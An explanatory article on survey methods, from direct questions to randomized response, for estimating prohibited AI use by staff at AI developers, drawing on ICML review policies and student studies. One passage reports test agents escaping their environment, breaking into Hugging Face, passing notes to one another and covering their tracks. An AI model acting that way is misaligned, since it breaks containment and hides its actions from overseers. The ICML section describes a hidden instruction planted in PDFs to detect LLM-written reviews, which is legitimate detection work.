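# Can surveys measure prohibited AI use by the staff of AI developers?

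## What counts as prohibited AI use at an AI developer, and why ask the staff?

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies set rules on how their own staff may use AI systems. Prohibited AI use is any use of an AI system that breaks a rule binding on the user. How common it is matters to anyone who relies on the developers' safety promises, since employees work with the most powerful models before the public does. But the people who know most about it have good reason to keep quiet, because an employee who breaks the rules can lose their job.

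Survey researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades with tax evasion, benefit fraud and drug use. Some of their methods hide what any one answer means. In randomized response, respondents roll a die or toss a coin that only they can see, and the result scrambles their answer. In the item count technique, respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them. The bogus pipeline instead leads respondents to believe that the researchers can detect a lie. Whether these methods could produce a believable figure for an AI developer's staff depends first on what the figure would count.

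### The rules and the ways to break them

Many of the rules are ordinary company policy on laptops, software and confidential data. Others come from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on the tests, safeguards and approvals its models require. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

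The most familiar breach is putting confidential data into a tool that the company has not approved. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks by itself, running commands and connecting to a user's other services. In early 2026 a Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. Companies imposed such bans because they feared privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026).

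Meta reportedly restricts better-known tools as well. CBINEWS's *Meta 严禁内部工程师使用 Claude 与 Codex* (2026), a Chinese trade report that relies on unnamed insiders, describes an internal document of May 2026 limiting AI engineers' use of Claude Code and Codex, the coding assistants of Anthropic and OpenAI. The concern was that company secrets might leak and that outputs from rivals' models might get into Meta's own training data, in breach of the rivals' terms of service. All of this is evidence that rules exist, but it doesn't show whether anyone broke them.

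An employee can also misuse a tool that the company did approve. Take a hypothetical engineer who has access to an unreleased model to test it for security flaws, but uses it to write code for a friend's start-up. Only the purpose breaks the rules, since the model belongs to the company and the engineer is allowed to use it.

Staff can also break the rules by running an agent without a required approval or safeguard. OpenAI's framework defines a Critical level of dangerous capability, at which a model needs safeguards even during development. Someone who ran such a model with the safeguards off, and had no authority to switch them off, would break whatever internal rule implements that commitment. The published framework describes what the company will do, but the rule that binds individual staff may be in an internal document that outsiders cannot read.

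Staff can also skip a required review. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives, and said the change had bypassed its code review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Editing a prompt counts as "use" of an AI system only under a broad definition, so a survey meant to cover it would have to mention it explicitly.

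The rules also change over time. By August 2026 OpenAI was calling its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. If the report about Meta is right, an engineer there could have freely done something in April 2026 that the company restricted in May. So a figure for prohibited use means little without a stated period and version of the rule.

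### Whose conduct counts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. Anthropic likewise said that its Claude models lacked the safety monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the laboratories often have not had much safety testing.

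An employee who ran such a test as the company had designed it broke no rule, even if the test seems reckless, and could honestly answer no to a survey about rule-breaking. The same goes for a release with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had recommended, provided that the leadership rejected the recommendation, as the framework allows. Whether an action breaks a rule depends on authority, which is not quite the same as rank. A team leader who waives a check that only the board may waive has still broken a rule. The Grok case shows how hard this can be to judge from outside, since the public has only xAI's word that nobody with authority approved the change.

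The count also excludes rule-breaking by the AI systems themselves. According to the accounts that Gioino collects, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had passed notes to one another for months and tried to cover their tracks. No survey of staff could measure that. If a person launches an agent without approval and the agent then does something forbidden of its own accord, only the launch counts as prohibited use.

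### What a breach can cost

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees and that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

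The three tell it differently. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he said that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that she had permission to access it for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring,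 and they say in the letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI replied that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes and that it does not fire people for raising concerns, according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. OpenAI did not disclose the specifics, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

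None of these accounts describes the misuse of an AI system. The case is evidence that an AI developer will dismiss people for breaking its information rules. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had already fired two researchers in 2024. The closest parallel for AI use is the Meta executive's warning about OpenClaw, which was only a threat. Still, an employee deciding how to answer a survey will probably not distinguish carefully between information rules and rules on AI use.

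Staff may also be unsure what the rules forbid. Korbak and colleagues complain in their letter that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but where staff are unsure, the question "Did you break a rule?" partly measures how well they know the rules. It would be safer to ask about a specific act and let the researcher decide whether a rule forbade it.

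### What logs, audits and internal reports leave out

A developer already has ways to find prohibited use. Its computers log what people do, auditors examine some of the logs, and staff can report themselves or one another.

Logs cover company systems, so they miss an employee who types a confidential plan into a chatbot on their own phone. They are also poor evidence of purpose. Wang's log entry would look the same whether she opened the email by accident or deliberately, and the engineer's Sunday project would look much like extra testing. Auditors tend to find the problems that somebody thought to look for. An internal report depends on a colleague noticing the act, recognising it as a breach and being willing to report it. Reporting channels also vary in what they cover. In answers to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, xAI listed only breaches of law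 under its whistleblowing policy, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also listed breaches of their safety frameworks.

In a survey, researchers ask the staff themselves, and a person who broke the rules knows about the phone and what the Sunday project was for. A survey of this kind can't identify that person, because researchers design the more protective methods so that no answer can incriminate anyone. But it might estimate the share of staff who broke the rules. If a company's logs flagged 15 people in a year and a trustworthy survey pointed to 200, the company would learn that its logs were probably missing most of them.

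A survey is useful here only if its answers are trustworthy, and the evidence on that comes from other settings. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that compare survey answers with the truth about the same individuals. The studies fall into six domains: crime, economic outcomes, education, health, moral behaviour and voting. AI use at work is not one of them, so applying their lessons to AI developers takes some guesswork.

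### A hundred imaginary employees

Suppose a researcher picks 100 employees at random from a developer with several thousand staff and asks each one directly whether they put confidential data into an unapproved AI tool in the past twelve months. Suppose also that the researcher knows the true answer for all 100, which a researcher would not know in practice.

| | Answered yes | Answered no | Total |
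|---|---|---|---|
| Did it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Did not do it | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of a defined group that did a given thing in a given period, here 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people who did it that the survey wrongly counts as not having done it, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not do it that the survey wrongly counts as having done it, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. An innocent person might say yes after misreading the question, clicking carelessly or misremembering which tools the company had approved.

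The survey's estimate is the share who answered yes, 12%. In general,

estimate = prevalence × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

which here gives 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.12.

False negatives lower the estimate and false positives raise it, so the two can cancel out. Suppose 20 of 100 people have used AI in a prohibited way, but only 8 admit it. If 15% of the other 80 wrongly say yes, they add 12, and the estimate of 20 is exactly right even though most of the yeses are false. Bursztyn and colleagues include only studies with individual-level data, partly because comparing totals cannot separate true answers from false ones. False positives distort the estimate more when the behaviour is rare. If only 2 of the 100 had done it and both admitted it, a false positive rate of 5% among the other 98 would add about 5 more yeses, making the estimate more than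 three times the true figure.

Chance also adds error. Another random draw of 100 employees might give 10 yeses, or 15. The standard error is the typical distance by which chance moves an estimate from its long-run average. For a plain yes-or-no question it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who say yes and n is the number of people who answer. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, it is about 3.2 percentage points. Roughly 95 samples in 100 land within two standard errors of the long-run average, so most such surveys would give between 6% and 18%. Asking 400 people would halve the standard error but would not correct the false answers, so the long-run average would still be 12% when the true share is 20%.

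### Why people hide what they did

Social desirability bias is the tendency of respondents to shift their answers towards what they or other people would approve of. Bursztyn and colleagues trace it to three motives. Material cost is the fear of tangible consequences such as prosecution, lost benefits or, in one of their examples, losing a job after admitting to workplace misconduct. Social image is the worry that other people will think less of the respondent. Self-image is the discomfort respondents feel when admitting something that clashes with how they like to see themselves, and it can affect answers even when they are certain that nobody will trace them.

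All three could affect answers at an AI developer. A researcher who joined a company to make AI safe may not want to admit, even privately, to having skipped a safety check. The effect of social image is harder to predict. Bursztyn and colleagues define the desirable answer by what the respondent thinks their reference group expects, and an engineer's reference group may well be their team rather than the compliance department. If the whole team regards a ban on a coding tool as red tape, an engineer loses no respect by admitting to using it, and a few people might even exaggerate their use.

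The risk of dismissal does not shrink in this way, because the company decides whom to dismiss whatever the team thinks. The employer may also own the laptop the respondent uses to answer, and may have commissioned the survey. Korbak and colleagues say that their own firing has left former coworkers afraid to speak. Employees whose right to stay in the country depends on the job have even more to lose.

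For this motive, Bursztyn and colleagues recommend the methods that give the strongest anonymity. A promise to leave names off the form may not be enough. Worker numbers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace that many researchers use for surveys, looked anonymous but could be traced to individuals. Postcode, sex and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population. In a safety team of thirty, job title and starting month might be enough to identify someone, and these respondents would think to check whether their answers could be traced to them.

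## How honestly do people answer when asked outright?

The simplest way to measure rule-breaking is to ask respondents outright whether they broke the rule. Direct questions are cheap and easy to understand, and for a given number of respondents they give a smaller standard error than methods that hide individual answers. Those methods are worth using only if people lie when asked directly. How much they lie depends heavily on the topic.

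### Answers checked against records

One of the starkest cases in the review by Bursztyn and colleagues is business tax evasion in Uganda. Markhof and colleagues (2025) asked firms whether they had evaded tax and compared the answers with what the same firms had done. Of the firms that had evaded tax, 85% said they had not. If the 20 rule-breakers among the hundred imaginary employees denied it at the same rate, only 3 would admit to breaking the rules.

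Firms that had paid their taxes hardly ever said they had evaded them. Bursztyn and colleagues give a false positive rate of 5% for the direct question, but they define it unusually, as the share of firms *reporting* evasion that had not in fact evaded. The usual measure, the share of honest firms that report evasion, is probably much lower. Suppose 100 of 200 firms evade tax and 15 of the evaders admit it. If 5% of all admissions are false, fewer than 1% of the honest firms have falsely confessed.

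This lopsidedness is good evidence that the evaders were hiding something, because respondents who were merely careless would err in both directions. Bursztyn and colleagues find the same pattern for other disapproved behaviour, and the reverse for behaviour people are proud of. Non-voters, for example, often claim to have voted, while voters seldom deny it. The lopsidedness also makes an admission much more reliable than a denial. In the example of 200 firms, about 95% of the yeses are true, but 85 of the roughly 184 noes come from evaders.

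On other topics, errors in self-reports range from large to trivial. Self-reported rates of social security fraud, and of cheating in some experiments, are less than half the true rates. In those experiments, researchers gave participants a chance to cheat, for example by letting them grade their own test, and later asked whether they had. People also substantially underreport bankruptcy, but they are only moderately reluctant to say they applied for unemployment benefits. Most former students who failed a class admit it. In five decades of Norwegian election surveys, respondents' answers about whether they voted match the official register 96% of the time, though considerably less often among young respondents with little education.

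Crime is near the bad end of this range, as one would expect, because someone who admits to a crime risks punishment as well as embarrassment. An AI developer's employee who ran a model without a required safeguard seems closer to the tax evader than to the student who failed a class. But it would be a mistake to use the 85% to scale up a developer's survey results, because the studies differ in country, population, wording and what respondents stood to lose. A Ugandan firm's fear of the tax authority may be stronger or weaker than an engineer's fear of dismissal. A researcher without records to check the answers against cannot tell whether the survey is more like the Norwegian one or the Ugandan one.

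### What a promise of anonymity is worth

Researchers usually address respondents' fear by promising that nobody will trace their answers. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the evidence that this works is limited. A 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan found that people were more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when researchers assured them of anonymity. But Barmettler and colleagues (2012) hid participants' identities from the experimenters in games about sharing and trust, and found no significant effect on their behaviour. Sharing money differs from confessing to an offence, so the second result doesn't really contradict the first.

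A promise of anonymity can only help if the respondent believes it. Bursztyn and colleagues compare such promises to what economists call cheap talk, because anyone can make them and the promise alone gives the listener little reason to trust it. Too much reassurance can also backfire. An employee who has to read three paragraphs about data protection before a question on coding tools may reasonably wonder why the question is so dangerous, and then skip it or give a safe answer.

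People answer more honestly on some topics when there is no interviewer. In an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a phone interview or a web survey and checked their answers against the voter register. On the phone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web, about a third fewer. Only 0.3% in each group wrongly said they had *not* voted.

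Social security fraud is a counterexample: in the comparison by Bursztyn and colleagues, people who had committed it underreported it more in a computer interview than face to face. A plausible reason is that a computer reduces the embarrassment of admitting fraud but may not ease the fear of losing benefits, which depends on where the answer ends up. Similarly, a web survey would spare an AI developer's staff the embarrassment of facing an interviewer, but it would do less to protect their answers from an employer with access to their laptops.

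Researchers can also try to make the admission less shameful, for instance by opening with a sentence such as "People vary in how closely they follow their company's AI rules." Bursztyn and colleagues advise keeping the opening under twenty-five words and avoiding moral terms like "responsible". The evidence for this technique is mixed, and respondents who learn that rule-breaking is normal may report some that they didn't do.

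### Students' own AI use, and their friends'

Few studies of AI use can check answers against records as good as a tax audit or an electoral register, and some accept the answers unchecked. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports that about a third of students who had generated code with AI admitted to AI plagiarism in an anonymous survey. Its conclusion that students are not shy of admitting it doesn't follow, because nobody knows how many of the other two-thirds had also plagiarized. The researchers offered 15 students an interview on the subject, and only one accepted. Some of the other 14 may have been afraid of losing their anonymity, and others may just have been busy.

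Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tried to detect whether students hide their AI use. They anonymously surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, while about 90% thought the average student did.

Surveys can ask students about their peers' AI use because a student who is ashamed of their own use has no reason to be ashamed of anyone else's. Kale argues in the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* that, since the respondents are one another's peers, their answers about themselves and about their peers estimate the same figure and should not differ much on average. If they do, the gap might show how much people are hiding.

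The researchers think it mostly does. They showed the results to a second group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap, and many pointed to shame. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, respondents said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do coursework independently, and one mentioned fear of being caught and expelled. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast, Imas said the true figure is probably much closer to 90% than to 60%, but acknowledged that nobody can be sure without seeing what students do on their computers.

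But the gap could also appear if every student told the truth about themselves and misjudged everyone else. Students see ChatGPT open on laptops around them and don't notice the people who aren't using it. The Hechinger Report points out that research has often found that students overestimate their peers' drinking, drug use and casual sex. One of the 98 students suggested that a small portion of heavy users leads others to assume that most people use AI. Imas supports his guess of 90% partly with what he sees on laptops when he walks to the back of his classroom, which could mislead him in the same way. The 98 students may know their own motives, but they can't settle the matter because they are no better placed than the first group to know how many people on campus use AI.

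If the researchers asked about "the average student", as The Hechinger Report describes it, the wording creates a further problem. Suppose that 60% of students use AI. The average student is then an AI user, and every well-informed respondent should say so. Even if everyone answered honestly and judged correctly, the survey would find that 60% of respondents use AI and 100% say the average student does.

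The answers on frequency are less open to this objection. According to Imas, the most common answer about a student's own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer about other people was four to five days. Comparing a most common answer with a median isn't ideal, but it would be surprising if the wording alone produced a gap that large. So students either hide some of their use or overestimate their friends', and quite possibly do both. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a different method, the item count technique, and found signs of hiding among undergraduates in Vietnam.

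At an AI developer, questions about peers would work better for some breaches than for others. Colleagues will probably notice if half the team uses a forbidden coding assistant. They are unlikely to know about someone who skipped a safety check alone at night, so answers about peers could be too low as well. Fifty people could also report knowing of a breach because they all heard about the same notorious incident. Bursztyn and colleagues say that such questions work best when respondents know the group well and the researcher has defined it clearly. A team of ten would qualify, but its members might well take a question about what colleagues have done as a request to inform on them.

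Imas also points out that the bias can go in the opposite direction, because people may exaggerate their AI use in a workplace where managers want everyone to use it. Staff at an AI developer could well overstate how much they use AI in general while concealing any use that breaks a rule.

### Denials that can be set beside keystrokes

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, had something closer to a record of AI use. In July and August 2025 they paid people on two online platforms, Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to answer a survey about drones and privacy. The survey page recorded what respondents copied and pasted, as the consent form had told them it would. Someone who copies the questions and pastes in long answers from elsewhere has probably used a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At the end, Xu and Malkin asked respondents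 whether they had used an LLM or other AI to fill out the survey, and told them that the answer would not affect their pay.

All 150 respondents on Prolific denied using AI, but copy-and-paste traces identified five apparent users among them. Four were in the baseline group of 50 (8%), and one was in a group of 50 that took a longer version.

On Mechanical Turk, 83.7% of the baseline group were flagged because they left copy-and-paste traces, admitted using AI, or both, and 38.8% admitted it. Calculating from the percentages, I estimate that 39 of the group's 49 respondents left traces and that 17 of those 39 admitted using AI. The other 22 denied it, which would be a false negative rate of 56% if every trace came from AI use.

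The checks for AI use are not always right, and Xu and Malkin say they had no ground truth. Someone who writes in a separate program and pastes the text in could look like an AI user. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of the respondents in the baseline group had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. Xu and Malkin also suspect that some of the people there who said yes were clicking at random. Five people on Prolific are too few to support any percentage.

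Most of these respondents had broken no rule of the study, either. Xu and Malkin asked only one of the five groups, recruited on Prolific, not to use AI, and they did not enforce the request. Nobody in that group was flagged, which might mean that a polite request works, but with only 50 people in each group, a fall from 4 to 0 could well be chance. The study is therefore weak evidence about rule-breaking. It does suggest that some people will deny using AI even when nobody has forbidden it and they have been promised that their pay is safe, probably because they are embarrassed or doubt the promise.

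### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

A much larger case, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), involves an explicit ban, a real penalty and people who resemble the staff of AI developers. ICML is one of the main places where AI researchers publish. In 2026 it received 24,661 papers and relied on almost 18,000 researchers to review them. Many had to review in order to submit their own papers, and ICML calls them reciprocal reviewers.

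The organisers offered two policies, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) set out in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. Policy A banned reviewers from using LLMs. Policy B let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. While designing the policies, the organisers surveyed past reviewers anonymously and asked whether those who preferred Policy B would comply if they had to follow Policy A. They concluded from the answers that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". But they recommended taking the results with "a giant grain of salt", because the question was hypothetical, respondents might want to look moral, and people who answer surveys may be more likely to follow rules.

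The organisers then assigned reviewers to the two policies. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said they were happy with either policy. The review form required reviewers to affirm that they had fully complied with their assigned policy, and warned that any deviation could lead to the rejection of their own papers. In effect, everyone who submitted a review was asked directly, under their own name, whether they had broken the rules, and answered that they had not.

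The organisers could check some of those answers because they had put an instruction, hidden from human readers, in the PDF of each paper. It was an instruction for any LLM that processed the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. When both phrases appeared in a review, a person read it to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer noticing the instruction and commenting on it. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000.

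The conference organisers detected 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. They deleted those reviews and removed from the reviewer pool 51 people who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. The 506 included 398 reciprocal reviewers, and the conference rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Some of those caught later wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

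#### The missing denominator

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, as the organisers said, but this isn't the violation rate because the total includes tens of thousands of reviews by people whom Policy B allowed to use LLMs. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that reviewers wrote roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. The hidden phrases exposed about 1.5% of those.

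Prevalence, though, is a share of people. Kim and colleagues report that 63% of reviewers were under the ban, which is about 11,300 people. The 506 who were caught are about 4.5% of them. This is three times the rate for reviews, because each reviewer wrote between four and five reviews on average and most of those caught had used an LLM in only some of theirs.

Even 4.5% is a minimum. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. More importantly, the ban covered every use of an LLM, including asking a chatbot to explain a difficult proof and then writing the review unaided. The check could catch only reviewers who had given the model the paper and put its output in their review. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses".

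The check detected only a small part of LLM use. It flagged about 2.9% of the reviews under Policy B, which allowed many uses, so the organisers took no action. But 91.5% of the Policy B reviewers who answered a later survey said they had used an LLM.

#### What the reviewers said afterwards

That survey took place in July 2026, two months after the conference announced its decisions on papers. Kim and colleagues invited reviewers to answer anonymously, and 732 respondents said they had been under the ban. Of these, 165 (22.5%) reported using an LLM. All 165 should have affirmed on the review form that they had complied. The 22.5% is about five times the share of reviewers whom the organisers had caught, although Kim and colleagues excluded those reviewers from the survey.

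The order of the questions may have encouraged honest answers. Kim and colleagues first asked respondents whether they had used an LLM and what for, and only near the end asked which policy they had been under. The researchers worked out from these answers who had broken a rule, so nobody had to describe themselves as a rule-breaker. Among reviewers under Policy B, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade, such as asking a model to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Some respondents blamed their workload, and others said they had not been sure what was allowed.

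However, only about 7% of the conference's reviewers took part. The standard error on the 22.5% is about 1.5 percentage points, but this doesn't account for who chose to answer. Winners of the conference's top award for good reviewing made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all reviewers. Correcting for that raises the result only slightly, to 23.3%, but differences that nobody recorded can't be corrected for. Reviewers who felt guilty about breaking the rules may have ignored the invitation. Another 124 reviewers said they weren't sure which policy they had been under, and Kim and colleagues suspect that some of them were reluctant to say.

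A few of the admissions may also be false positives. The ban exempted inadvertent use of an LLM inside tools such as web search and spelling checkers, so a scrupulous reviewer who had read an AI summary above search results might have answered yes without breaking the rule.

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-written or mixed. It classed only 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. The other 48% were not necessarily violations, because such programs make mistakes and grammar checkers can leave AI-like wording in a text. A more reliable comparison uses only reviewers who would accept either policy, whom the organisers assigned to one at random. Pangram classed 48% of their reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under Policy B. So the ban changed reviewers' behaviour, but probably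 far less than the organisers had hoped.

| Evidence on reviewers under the ban | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted LLM use on the signed review form | Reviewers | Practically none |
| Hidden phrases in the review | Reviews | 1.5% |
| Hidden phrases in at least one review | Reviewers | About 4.5% |
| Admitted LLM use in the anonymous survey | Survey respondents | 22.5% |
| Pangram did not class the text as human-written | Reviews | About 48% |

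The true prevalence is probably higher than 22.5%, since people seldom admit to something they haven't done, and some who broke the rule presumably didn't admit it. It is unclear how much higher, because Kim and colleagues did not link survey answers to individual reviews, which they could hardly have done while keeping the survey anonymous. There is therefore no false negative rate to compare with the Ugandan one.

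The signed form and the survey still produced very different answers. Hundreds of machine-learning researchers had broken a rule on AI use that they had personally accepted. They denied it on the form, when the truth could have lost them a paper, and a good many admitted it in the survey, when it could no longer hurt them. The form was not a fair test of honesty, because reviewers could not submit a review without ticking the box. But a developer that asks its staff to certify every year that they have followed the AI policy is using much the same kind of form, and should expect to learn about as little from it.

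### When little is at stake

Many ordinary office workers admit to breaking AI rules even when a survey gives them no special protection. In a 2026 survey by PagerDuty, a software company, 66% of office workers said they had used AI that they thought was not permitted. This is a vendor's survey, so the exact figure may be unreliable. Respondents may also have been wrong about what their employers prohibited. Kim and colleagues cite a much larger study by Gillespie and colleagues (2025), with 48,340 respondents, in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy.

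These figures can't show how many people hid their AI use, but they do show that a direct question about forbidden use need not lead nearly everyone to deny it. This is presumably because most office workers don't expect to lose their job for using a chatbot. The same may be true of milder rules at an AI developer, such as a ban on a coding tool that the whole team considers needless bureaucracy. For those rules, a more complicated survey method would increase the standard error with little benefit.

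Answers to direct questions are much less trustworthy for the breaches that matter most to outsiders, such as running a dangerous model without its safeguards. Suppose 40% of a developer's staff admitted to using an unapproved coding tool and nobody admitted to skipping a safety review. The zero could mean that everyone takes safety reviews seriously, or that staff who skipped them hid it for fear of punishment.

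## How does randomized response work, and what does the privacy cost?

Randomized response gives people who skipped a safety review less reason to deny it. Each answer depends partly on a die or coin that only the respondent sees, so a yes doesn't prove that the respondent skipped a review. The researcher knows the probabilities and can use them to estimate how many people did.

The same example applies to every design below. A researcher picks 400 employees at random from a much larger staff and asks about one breach. The true prevalence is 10%, so about 40 of the 400 have committed it. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the estimate would have a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/400), or 1.5 percentage points. All the designs below have larger standard errors, even when they work as intended.

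### Warner's spinner

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) introduced the first design. Group A is the people who broke the rule, and Group B is everyone else. The interviewer gives each respondent a spinner that lands on A with a known probability p and otherwise on B. Respondents spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether it landed on their own group. A yes can therefore come from a rule-breaker whose spinner landed on A or from an innocent person whose spinner landed on B.

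With p = 3/4, about 30 of the 40 rule-breakers say yes, and so do about 90 of the 360 others. That makes 120 yeses, or 30%. In general,

yes rate = p × prevalence + (1 − p) × (1 − prevalence)

and solving for prevalence gives the estimator:

prevalence = (yes rate + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.10, which matches the true rate. If p were 1, this would be an ordinary direct question. If p were 1/2, everyone would say yes half the time whatever they had done, so the answers would contain no information. Warner describes moving p from 1 towards 1/2 as shifting the burden of cooperation from the respondent to the interviewer, who must survey more people to get the same precision.

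The burden is heavy. Warner splits the variance, which is the standard error squared, into a part due to sampling and a part due to the spinner:

variance = prevalence × (1 − prevalence)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

In the example the first part is 0.000225 and the second is 0.001875, so the spinner accounts for almost 90% of the total. The standard error is 4.6 points. About 95 in 100 such surveys would give an estimate between 1% and 19%, so a single survey would do little to show whether breaches are rare or common.

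The method assumes that respondents follow the instructions and report truthfully whether the spinner matches their group. Warner suggests that people may be more honest because each answer reveals less, but he treats how they would behave as an open empirical question. The later designs need the same assumption, and several were developed to make it more plausible.

### Forced response

In the forced-response design, chance sometimes determines the answer. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (2019) credits the idea to Richard Morton and Robert Boruch, who proposed it almost simultaneously. In a version that needs no special equipment, each respondent tosses a coin three times in private. Those who get three heads say yes and those who get three tails say no, whatever they have done. Everyone else answers truthfully.

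Let p be the probability that a respondent has to answer truthfully and q the probability that they have to say yes. A yes can come about in two ways. A share q of respondents say yes because of the coins, regardless of what they did. A further share p have to tell the truth, and among them the proportion who say yes equals the prevalence, so they add p × prevalence. Nobody belongs to both groups, so the shares simply add up:

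yes rate = q + p × prevalence

Subtracting q from both sides and dividing by p gives

prevalence = (yes rate − q)/p

Respondents who have to say no count in the total but not among the yeses, so p and q don't sum to 1.

With three coins, the chance of having to answer truthfully (p) is 3/4 and the chance of having to say yes (q) is 1/8. About 50 of the 400 employees toss three heads and say yes. About 30 of the 40 rule-breakers have to answer truthfully, so they also say yes. The researcher counts 80 yeses, or 20%, and estimates the share of rule-breakers as (0.20 − 0.125)/0.75 = 0.10.

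If 20% of 400 people answer yes, the standard error of that rate is 2.0 points. Dividing by p to get the estimate also divides the standard error by p, which raises it to 2.0/0.75, or 2.7 points. To match the 1.5-point standard error of a direct question answered honestly, the researcher would need about 1,260 respondents with this design, or about 3,730 with Warner's spinner at p = 3/4.

The method also works for counts, such as how many times someone used an unapproved tool last month. Some respondents, selected by chance, report a randomly assigned number instead of their true count. To estimate the true average, the researcher subtracts the assigned numbers' expected contribution from the average response, then divides by p.

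*The analysis of randomized response "ever" and "last year" questions* describes a Dutch online survey of 1,053 elite athletes about anabolic steroids, in which 538 got the forced-response version. Before each question and its answers appeared, these athletes pressed a key to stop two digital dice and added up the numbers. They had to trust that the website didn't record the dice. An engineer answering on a company laptop would have good reason to wonder whether it did, and might prefer to flip real coins.

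A more awkward problem is that innocent people who toss three heads have to answer yes, which sounds like a confession. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (Karmakar and Ghosh, 2025) cites a 1982 study of college students in which 25% of those who should have given a forced yes did not. If the same happened among the 400 employees, 12 or 13 yeses would be missing and the estimate would drop from 10% to 5.8%. With a rarer breach, the estimate could be negative.

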